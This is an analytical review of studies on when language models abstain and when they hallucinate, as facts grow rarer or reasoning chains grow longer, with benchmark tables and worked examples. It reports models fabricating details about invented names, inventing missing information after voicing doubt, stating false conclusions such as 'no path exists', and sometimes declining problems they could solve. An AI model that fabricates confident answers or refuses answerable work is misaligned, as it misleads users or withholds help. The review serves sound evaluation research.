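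One part of the study covers 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, sorted into ten groups by how many views each event's Wikipedia article received in its first year. The table shows six of the groups. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Typical first-year views | Recognized | Refused | Neither | Refused, as a share of everything not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,415 | 61% | 12% | 27% | 31% |
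| 16,514 | 66% | 12% | 22% | 35% |
| 67,583 | 77% | 6% | 17% | 26% |
| 251,374 | 83% | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| 1,223,071 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 3,312,033 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 20% |

From the most viewed group of events to the least viewed, recognition falls by 34 points, but refusal rises by only 11. The other 23 points come from an increase in responses that neither recognize the event nor refuse to answer. These include false accounts of the event and vague answers that only restate the question.

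The events are all fairly well known, so the table shows only the upper end of the recognition curve. A logistic curve through the first and last rows would reach 50% recognition at about 660 views, and one for refusals would reach 50% at about ten. Both curves would spread over more than a 100,000-fold range of views. These are long extrapolations, especially for refusals, where the rate in the top group is rounded to 1%. They suggest that, as views fell, the models would mostly fail to recognize an event well before they mostly declined to describe it.

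An average over 36 models can combine very different curves, though. Li and Shi report that their panel splits into a group that refuses often and a group that never refuses and always produces a confident-looking biography. Suppose 30% of the models refused every event they didn't recognize and the rest never refused. If all the models recognized the same share of events at each level of fame, refusals would always make up 30% of the unrecognized responses, which is close to what the table shows. For each model that refused, the refusal rate would rise by exactly as much as the recognition rate fell, and for the others it would stay at zero. The real panel is surely less tidy, but the averaged curve may not describe any single model in it.

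### A shared sense of what is famous

Models from different developers might decline similar questions if their estimates of their own knowledge depend mostly on how famous a subject is. To examine this, Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,350 pairs of names and asked which of the two they knew more about. The models could also answer "equal" or "neither".

The rankings built from these choices were very similar across models, with rank correlations of about 0.90. They also correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with how many of the 36 models knew each name. Among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no relation to its scores on questions about them. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect a general impression of fame, learned from similar training text, rather than each model's own knowledge.

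That conclusion seems too strong. The score for a model's own knowledge came from a single response per name and depended partly on which facts the reference answer included, so a low correlation was likely in any case. The study also looked at pairs in which the model knew only the less famous name. If models went only by fame, they would usually choose the more famous name, but they chose it at most 9% of the time. They often answered "neither", and GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of 26 such pairs. The percentages are rough with so few pairs, but they are hard to explain by fame alone.

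The same test included invented people and things. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one familiar to the model, the three models chose the invented name only once. They can evidently spot most invented names when asked which name is familiar.

### Similar knowledge, different willingness to answer

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, show how much abstention can differ between two models with similar knowledge. They drew subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each, including three details such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Each model answered 1,500 questions. They then used a program to sort the responses into abstentions, overviews that matched the subject's Wikipedia description, and overviews that didn't, which they counted as hallucinations about the subject.

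Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the description 38.8% of the time. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. The table adds four other models, with shares calculated from the published rates.

| | Matched | Hallucinated | Declined | Hallucinated, as a share of everything not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 30% | 31% | 49% |
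| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 59% | 3% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 25% | 6% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 7% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 22% | under 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 4% | 50% | 7% |

Llama 3.1 8B may have broader knowledge than Gemma 2 9B, although Robertson and colleagues say the two models' knowledge is equally broad. If Llama had answered every question, it would have matched between 39% and 70% of the descriptions, depending on how many of the declined subjects it could have described. Gemma could have matched at most 41%. The gap in hallucinations therefore can't be attributed entirely to how readily each model answers. Still, Gemma clearly answers far too often, since it declines 3% of the questions but can describe only about 40% of the subjects.

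GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate was 18 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 mini's, but its rate of correct answers was also 32 points lower. If GPT-5 mini could give at least as many correct answers as GPT-4.1 mini, which is likely, it declined more questions it could have answered correctly than questions it would have got wrong.

A match means only that the overview covered roughly the right thing. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, about 52% of the requested details in matching overviews were wrong or missing. The matching program agrees with human judgement 79% of the time.

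### Questions about things that don't exist

The hardest questions are about things that never existed. A model should always abstain on these because there are no facts to learn. Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench to measure how often models do. It contains 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are mostly events, creative works and places.

They made the terms by splicing words together, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made the other names by joining a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to rarer words, such as "Intelligent Human". Of 109,573 candidates, they removed 31,001 that appeared in the Dolma text in any of four capitalizations, then removed some of the names built on overused patterns.

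Some of the supposedly invented names probably still refer to real things. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as existing, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma, though many of those variants meant something else. Leaving out either group changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.7 points. Two readers found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, although the invented events and works sounded more generic.

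Some questions ask directly whether something exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it began or where it took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response was an abstention, and Jung and Gonen counted all other responses as hallucinations. The table gives the hallucination rates on 1,200 invented events, works and places.

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
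|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

Most of these models do far better when asked directly whether a name is real. gpt-oss-20b accepts only 5% of the invented names as real, but gives a location for 80% of them. This fits what Li and Shi found with pairs of names, and resembles results from probes inside models, where a clear signal that a name was unfamiliar often had no effect on the answer.

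A model that said "no" to everything would get 0% on the first question, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model can recognize invented names. Jung and Gonen also asked about real, common concepts. Most models abstained much more on the invented ones, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. But the three that hallucinated least, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so some of their success comes from being more willing to abstain in general.

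These results also suggest that some models' abstention curves have no midpoint. Gemma 3 12B declines only 14% to 23% of the questions that assume an invented event or work exists. Since it abstains this rarely on things with no training examples, greater obscurity probably wouldn't bring its abstention to 50%. Whether gpt-oss-20b reaches 50% depends on the wording, since it abstains 95% of the time on one kind of question and 20% on another. The logistic curve in the first section, which rises to 100% for the most obscure facts, overestimates how often models like these abstain.

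Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 included false claims about related things. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B responded that it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

### From invented things to rare ones

Rare facts are hard to collect and check, so invented names would be especially useful if models treated them like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented concepts with rates on rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and on common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Each comparison used 64 pairs of rates, covering eight models, four kinds of question, and both technical terms and other names. Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31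 with those on common ones.

A correlation shows that the two rates rise and fall together, not that they are equal. If models always declined exactly twice as often on invented concepts as on rare ones (90% versus 45%, or 60% versus 30%), the correlation would still be 1.0. The 64 points also provide much less evidence than 64 independent points would, because they come from only eight models, and a generally cautious model adds eight points with high abstention on both kinds of concept.

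The correlation may also be lower for common concepts because models often declined a question for not fitting the concept, explaining, for example, that the concept has no particular place of origin. These abstentions have little to do with how well known the concept is. They seldom appeared for invented or rare concepts, where the models' ways of declining were very similar.

The similarity still suggests that many models respond to a concept with a handful of mentions much as they do to one with none. For most purposes, PhantomBench should rank models reasonably well by how often they abstain on rare concepts. It can't replace questions about rare concepts for locating the point where models stop answering, because that requires abstention rates measured at several levels of exposure.

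### Larger models sometimes abstain less

Larger models know more rare facts, and we might expect them to be better at noticing what they don't know. Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3 and two of Llama 3. The table again gives hallucination rates on invented events, works and places.

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 14% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
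| Qwen 3 4B | 8% | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |

Qwen 3 improves steadily up to 14 billion parameters. At 32 billion, it does only as well as the smallest model on dates, and worse on places. Chance can't explain the reversal, since with 1,200 names the 95% margins of error are less than 3 points either way.

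The larger models are not much worse than the smaller ones at recognizing invented names. They seem to differ mostly in how they respond to questions that assume the name is real. Qwen 3 32B wrongly accepts 4% of invented technical terms as real, about the same as the 14B model, but its hallucination rate when asked where the terms came from is 14%, compared with 3% for the 14B model. The larger Llama accepts 11% of the invented terms, compared with 14% for the smaller one, but it explains the meaning of 51% of them, compared with 26%.

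The Llama comparison also mixes size with version, because the 8-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion one is the later Llama 3.3. Results from Robertson and colleagues suggest that the version matters a great deal. In their test, Llama 3.1 declined to answer 31% of the questions at 8 billion parameters and 38% at 405 billion, while Llama 3.3 70B declined only 6%. If size were responsible, the largest model should not have declined so often. A difference in post-training between the two versions more likely explains most of the rise from 1% to 16% on dates. Qwen 3 32B belongs to the same release as the smaller Qwen 3 models, but a developer doesn't necessarily post-train every size in the same way.

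Across the 15 open models in KGHaluBench, abstention has no clear relation to size. The rank correlation is −0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models. The developer seems to matter more. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models declined to answer 56% and 39% of the questions, while DeepSeek's two models, several times larger, declined 6% and 2%. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, declined less than 1%.

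Further training in a special field can have a similar effect. Jung and Gonen used invented medical and legal terms to compare three models adapted to those fields with the general models they came from. MedGemma hallucinated on 47% of the questions, compared with 90% for Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for Mistral, and the legal model SaulLM on 90%, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. All three had extra training in their field, so the added knowledge doesn't determine whether a model hallucinates more or less.

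### How a model can know more and abstain worse

Knowing more facts can raise a model's hallucination rate even if its rule for when to answer stays the same. For example, a model might answer only when it recognizes the subject of a question. If a small model recognizes the subjects of 40 out of 100 questions and has the requested fact for 20 of them, it would answer 20 questions without having the fact. If a larger model recognizes 90 and has the fact for 60, it would answer 30 without having the fact.

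| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Larger model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The larger model is three times as accurate, and its net score (right minus wrong) is 30 rather than 0. But it also gives more wrong answers, and its hallucination rate is three times as high, because it recognizes the subjects of most of the facts it lacks and so tends to answer instead of declining. If an even larger model recognized every subject and knew 95 of the 100 facts, it would give only five wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

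The numbers are invented, but the pattern has some support in KGHaluBench. When the five open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters didn't abstain, 55% of their overviews failed to match the subject. For the ten proprietary models, which are probably much larger, the figure was 13%. Among the overviews that did match, the share of requested details that were wrong or missing fell less, from 52% to 29%. Stronger models misidentify the subject much less often, so a larger share of their remaining errors are missing details about subjects they recognize.

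These errors, like the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, are also hard to detect from the model's internal states. A larger model has more associations with almost any subject, so more of its gaps in knowledge may be hard to distinguish from what it knows.

This can't be the whole explanation for PhantomBench, where the model has never learned the full name, though its parts may be familiar. Seven open models tended to hallucinate more often about invented names that closely resembled the real names they came from, and about those to which a language model assigned a higher probability as text. Both correlations were only about 0.2, so resemblance accounts for a small part of the differences between names. Resemblance also wouldn't explain why Qwen 3 32B can usually tell that a term is invented and still give an origin for it. That looks more like a difference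 in the rule for when to answer, which post-training can shift toward answering or abstaining at any model size.

Recognizing more subjects should therefore make a model answer more often, while better use of its own uncertainty should make it abstain more often. The number of parameters does not determine which effect is stronger. In the two studies that tested several sizes of the same model family, larger models abstained more in some cases and less in others.

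### Where frontier models stand

AA-Omniscience shows how current models compare. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That is half as many as the original version by Jackson and colleagues. The company removed questions that no longer distinguished the models because they had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores.

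The hallucination rate is still the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully right.

Models have improved quickly over the past year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13 soon after the benchmark came out in November 2025. In April 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20. On the harder v1.1, the best figures on the Artificial Analysis board are now 79% accuracy, a net score of 67 and a 4% hallucination rate.

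The models that know the most are still not the ones that abstain most reliably. Claude Fable 5.2, run at three levels of reasoning effort, takes the top three places for accuracy, and its scores imply a hallucination rate of nearly 60% at each level. This high rate is compatible with the pattern in the invented example, in which a very knowledgeable model has few unfamiliar subjects left to decline. But Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4%, which shows that a frontier developer can achieve a low rate and that a model with ample knowledge doesn't have to guess often.

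Very small models can also do well on this measure. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly everything. If it got 5% of the questions right, a 1% hallucination rate would mean it declined about 94% and got about 1% wrong. Declining that often would avoid most errors, but it would show little ability to tell which questions the model could answer.

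### Why one score per model is not a curve

Neither the hallucination rate nor the net score shows at which difficulty levels a model abstains. Here are two invented models that know the same facts. Each gets 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard questions.

| | Right (both models) | Model A: wrong | Model A: declined | Model B: wrong | Model B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
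| Medium | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 150 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Models A and B both have an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 25. Model A declines half of the questions it can't get right at every level, so it abstains gradually more as questions get harder. Model B declines three quarters of the hard questions and none of the others. A user would therefore get twice as many wrong answers from model B as from model A on medium questions, but a third as many on hard ones.

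The mix of questions also affects the hallucination rate. If a benchmark drops its easiest questions, as AA-Omniscience did in October, model B's rate falls from 50% to 46% without any change in its behaviour, while model A's stays at 50%.

Artificial Analysis breaks its net scores down by field and by programming language. Turning those scores into curves would require ordering the questions by difficulty and running each model a second time without letting it abstain. The public questions may be enough for this, because net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models when v1.1 came out.

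## When difficulty is the number of reasoning steps

A problem can also be hard because it takes many steps, even when the prompt supplies every fact the model needs. Rarity then matters much less. A model adding a long column of numbers can add any two of them, but one mistake makes the total wrong. Even if mistakes are rare at each step, the chance of making at least one grows with the number of steps.

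### How errors build up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability r, the steps are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. Its accuracy on a problem with n steps is then

accuracy = rⁿ.

A model that is 95% reliable per step solves 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step problems. Its accuracy falls to 50% between 13 and 14 steps. Raising per-step reliability to 99% moves that point to about 69 steps but doesn't change the width of the curve on a logarithmic scale. At any per-step reliability, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the number of steps increases 22-fold, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

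Mixing easy and hard problems makes the fall in accuracy more gradual, and so can a model's ability to catch its own mistakes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over much less than a 22-fold range in the number of steps, some part of the simple picture must be wrong. Each step may become less reliable as the problem grows, or small errors may do no harm until enough of them accumulate. If a solution is still correct after two errors but not after three, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over only a fivefold range. A sharp fall alone therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning properly.

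### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) graded difficulty by the size of four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. The team collected 25 attempts at each size from models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a program checked every move.

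Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below their length limits.

Plotting accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi against the number of disks makes failure from accumulated errors look more sudden than it is, because n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves and each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. A model that got each move right 99.5% of the time would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten.

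Even so, accuracy seems to fall more sharply than it would if reliability per move were constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, constant reliability would give 66% with eight disks. Where the first mistake occurs also suggests that reliability changes with the number of disks. With eight disks, models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50. If half of the attempts failed by move 50, reliability was about 98.6% per move, which would give only 65% success on the 31 moves that five disks require. Claude also tended to fail earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

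The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty when comparing different kinds of puzzles. Claude could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, often making a mistake by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so rarity may also matter here.

### The dispute over the collapse

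Lawsen (2025), in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the longest puzzles might not fit within the models' output limits. The strength of this objection depends on what a model has to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 6,400 moves, enough for twelve disks. But if the model rewrites the whole list of moves so far after every move, it needs about 5 × (number of moves)² tokens, and at most six disks fit, which is close to where the collapse began.

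That second reading seems too demanding. The prompt asked for the complete list with each solution the model explored, and 25 complete lists for eight disks would fit within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistakes came long before the end of the solution and that the models stopped well short of the limit. They also removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised paper.

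The objection about River Crossing was clearly right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three people can carry at most five pairs across under these rules, and the original test included larger groups. Those puzzles have no solution, but a model that correctly said so would get no credit, because the test accepted only a working list of moves. The revised paper drops them and notes that models mostly failed from three pairs on, when the puzzle can still be solved.

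Shojaee and colleagues also argue that random token sampling didn't cause the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 failed at about the same sizes on most puzzles when it always chose its most probable token. This rules out one source of error, but a model can make mistakes without randomness, and those build up too.

Giving models a solution algorithm didn't help either. The team takes this as evidence that models struggle to carry out logical steps. That is a fair reading for the Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm for the checkers puzzle was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find out which moves worked.

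*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that accuracy may collapse because small random errors accumulate. It tested models on only the first c moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy again collapsed as c grew, and the curve closely fit a model of accumulating errors. The collapse can therefore be explained without assuming a separate failure of reasoning, although other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

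### Looking ahead in a graph

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a task whose solution doesn't grow exponentially. The prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, and the model must find a path from one point to another. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search from the start needed to tell which first step is correct, and by branching, the number of links leaving the start.

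On an older benchmark of this kind, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%, but the average lookahead was below two. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200 for the reasoning models, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more. Each combination of lookahead and branching had only ten examples, which gives a margin of error of about 31 points around a score of 50%, so the exact steepness of the drop is uncertain.

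Running out of tokens doesn't explain the drop. The reasoning models rarely reached their length limits, and they wrote less as lookahead increased.

In a simpler version of the task, the graph was a single chain with no choices to make, yet accuracy still fell at large depths. When the prompt listed the links in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. The number of steps was the same, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the next link in a long, shuffled list. A longer chain means both more searches and a longer list to search, which could produce a sharp boundary without any sudden change in the model. If the chance of missing a link grows in proportion to the length of the list, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the chain becomes about 4.7 times longer, compared with about 22 times longer if that chance stays constant.

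The team also turned the graphs into statements such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, as random guessing would. The sample prompt ends mid-sentence for the model to complete, so it does little to encourage the model to decline.

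In a collection of real mathematical proofs, half are at least 16 lines long and a quarter are at least 32. If the number of lines is comparable to lookahead, as Rameshkumar and colleagues assume, many real proofs require more lookahead than these models handled reliably.

### A wrong turn leaves few traces

To see how the errors arose, the team read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15, it overlooked a link partway along the route, and in 5 it missed one of the links leaving the start. After missing the link, it searched correctly but along the wrong branch.

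This kind of error is hard to catch because every later step is consistent with the ones before it. It also resembles an abstention, but "There is no path" is a definite claim, and it was false because a path always existed in these graphs. An accurate report of the model's search would be that it hadn't found a path.

### Newer models

Both studies tested models that are now old. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gives some idea of progress up to March 2026. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of its 300 logic puzzles. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved 6.0%, GPT-5.1 7.7% and GPT-5.2 9.3%. The best score for any model answering in one go was 27%, and no model solved many of the larger puzzles.

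GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest effort setting as with no reasoning, but at that setting 35% of requests timed out or failed before returning an answer. These failures are neither wrong answers nor abstentions, so a success rate that counts them as unsolved puzzles understates what the model could do with a more reliable service.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles of adjustable size. It too reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to track. So by spring 2026, reasoning models had moved the boundary but not removed it. Today's frontier models are newer than either test, and their boundary may be much further out.

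### What abstention would look like

If a model detected some of its errors and declined to answer whenever it did, its abstention rate would also rise with the number of steps. The table assumes a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and detects half of its errors.

| Steps | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | 36% | 24% | 40% |
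| 40 | 13% | 23% | 64% |
| 80 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Wrong answers are most common on problems of intermediate length, just as they were for facts of intermediate rarity in the first section. On very long problems, the model is almost certain to detect at least one mistake. The same arithmetic would apply to questions that chain several facts together, if the model had a fixed chance of detecting each missing fact.

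### Training a model to decline hard problems

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write out their reasoning, judge whether it was reliable, and then give an answer or say "I don't know". They trained only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B also said "I don't know" more often on harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty.

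| Problems | Declined |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, two steps | 2.1% |
| GSM8K, three or four steps | 5.4% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 14.8% |
| MATH, level 1 | 3.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 8.5% |
| MATH, level 3 | 15.1% |
| MATH, level 4 | 22.4% |
| MATH, level 5 | 31.8% |

Huang and colleagues describe this steady rise as calibrated awareness of the model's limits, but a rising rate can still be far too low at every level. The paper gives no error rates for individual levels, so the best available comparison is between whole test sets.

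| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when it answers everything | 12% | 45% |
| Declined when free to | 6% | 17% |
| Wrong when free to decline | 9% | 33% |

On MATH, the model declines far fewer problems than it would get wrong, and the gap is much larger than on GSM8K. Its average accuracy on MATH is 55% when it answers every problem, so its accuracy on level 5 is very likely below half, yet it declines fewer than a third of level 5 problems.

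The reward helps explain the gap. For each problem, the training program collected 16 attempts. Declining earned a reward if none of the attempts was right and a penalty if any was. Going by the published weights, if the other 15 attempts all give answers, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the model's chance of being right is below about 4%. This is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.04 points for a wrong answer, so the training encouraged the model to answer even when it would almost certainly be wrong.

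The abstentions were well targeted. The team extracted a draft answer from the reasoning before the model judged it. Across four test sets, the model declined to answer 28% of the problems where its draft was wrong and only about 1% of those where it was right. Still, 61% of wrong drafts led to a wrong final answer, so a better threshold for abstaining would probably have helped this model more than a better signal of whether its draft was right.

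In one example, the model had to find a three-digit number with a certain property. It declined, writing that the search needed careful enumeration it couldn't do reliably by hand. It gave the length of the calculation as its reason, and it wasn't missing a fact.

### When "Unknown" is one of the options

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models often decline problems they can solve. They used two sets of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO, in which the model reads premises and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem in this test had a definite answer.

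GPT-5.4-nano answered 61.9% of the FLD problems correctly when it had to choose between true and false, but chose "Unknown" on 69.4% when that option was available. Random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right, so these figures don't show that the model chose "Unknown" on problems it could solve. If a model either solves a problem or guesses at random, an accuracy of 61.9% means it solved about 24% of the problems and guessed on the other 76%. The third column below applies this calculation to all three models.

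| | Right when forced | Implied guesses | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 47% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 32% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 26% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 24% | 15.4% |

In every case, the model chose "Unknown" no more often than it would have been guessing. The calculation treats all errors as guesses, though some are probably confident mistakes. Even where the totals are similar, the models may have declined the wrong problems.

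To check that, Ling and colleagues took the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. A model that was guessing would get about 50% right. The overall figure was 66.1%, which implies that the models knew the answers to about a third of the problems they had declined. The results ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, so some models did abstain unnecessarily. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which had seemed the most striking example of unnecessary abstention. That figure is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the model mostly couldn't solve the problems it had declined.

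Models chose the third option almost as often when its wording was changed to "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But a model that really was uncertain might also choose such a word if the prompt gave it no better way to decline.

Abstention also rose with proof length. FLD problems take from 1 to 20 steps, and the rank correlation between the number of steps and choosing "Unknown" was 0.30 to 0.36 in the three models. Proof length can't be the only cause, because the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

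Another problem with reading this as an abstention curve is that "Unknown" in these datasets ordinarily means that the premises don't settle the matter, which is a claim about the problem. A model that fails to find a long proof may conclude that none exists, just as DeepSeek-R1 concluded that there was no path. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models attributed the answer to the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Some of the rise in "Unknown" answers with depth may therefore be wrong answers about the logic rather than abstentions.

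In the Gemma 4 family, larger instruction-trained models chose "Unknown" less often than smaller ones, while larger base models chose it more often. The base and instruction-trained versions differed most at the smallest sizes and behaved similarly at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

### Missing information and reasoning training

Some problems can't be answered with any number of reasoning steps because they leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including school maths problems with the context deleted. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. More careful calculation can't supply the weight, so the model has to notice that it's missing.

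The team compared two reasoning models with the instruction-trained models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions, where their training had improved accuracy. One of them, s1.1, answered more of the solvable problems correctly when it had a larger reasoning budget, but its abstention on the unsolvable ones stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing detail.

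Checkpoints from the Tülu 3 models help locate the cause. Training on example responses and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made abstention worse. This fits the incentive argument from the first section, since rewarding only correct answers never favours declining to answer.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models from six families. They warned every model that information might be missing. The instruction-trained models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reasoning models did worse. The reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept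 reasoning. In a small comparison study, people recognized unanswerable questions more reliably and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

The team then trained four small reasoning models with a reward that discouraged this:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that identifies something missing. Declining an unanswerable question counted as correct. Abstention rose by about 15 percentage points and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

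Rewarding only correctness also improved abstention, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and declining them earned credit. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to weaken abstention, but it seems to when every training problem has an answer and the reward gives no credit for declining.

Shortening a model's reasoning is less suitable when a problem is hard because it takes many steps. A model can often notice early that a number is missing and stop, but on a forty-step problem it may need to work through most of the steps before it can tell whether its solution is correct. A plain length penalty cut accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points, three times the loss from the reward that targeted only the reasoning after the model had noticed the missing information.
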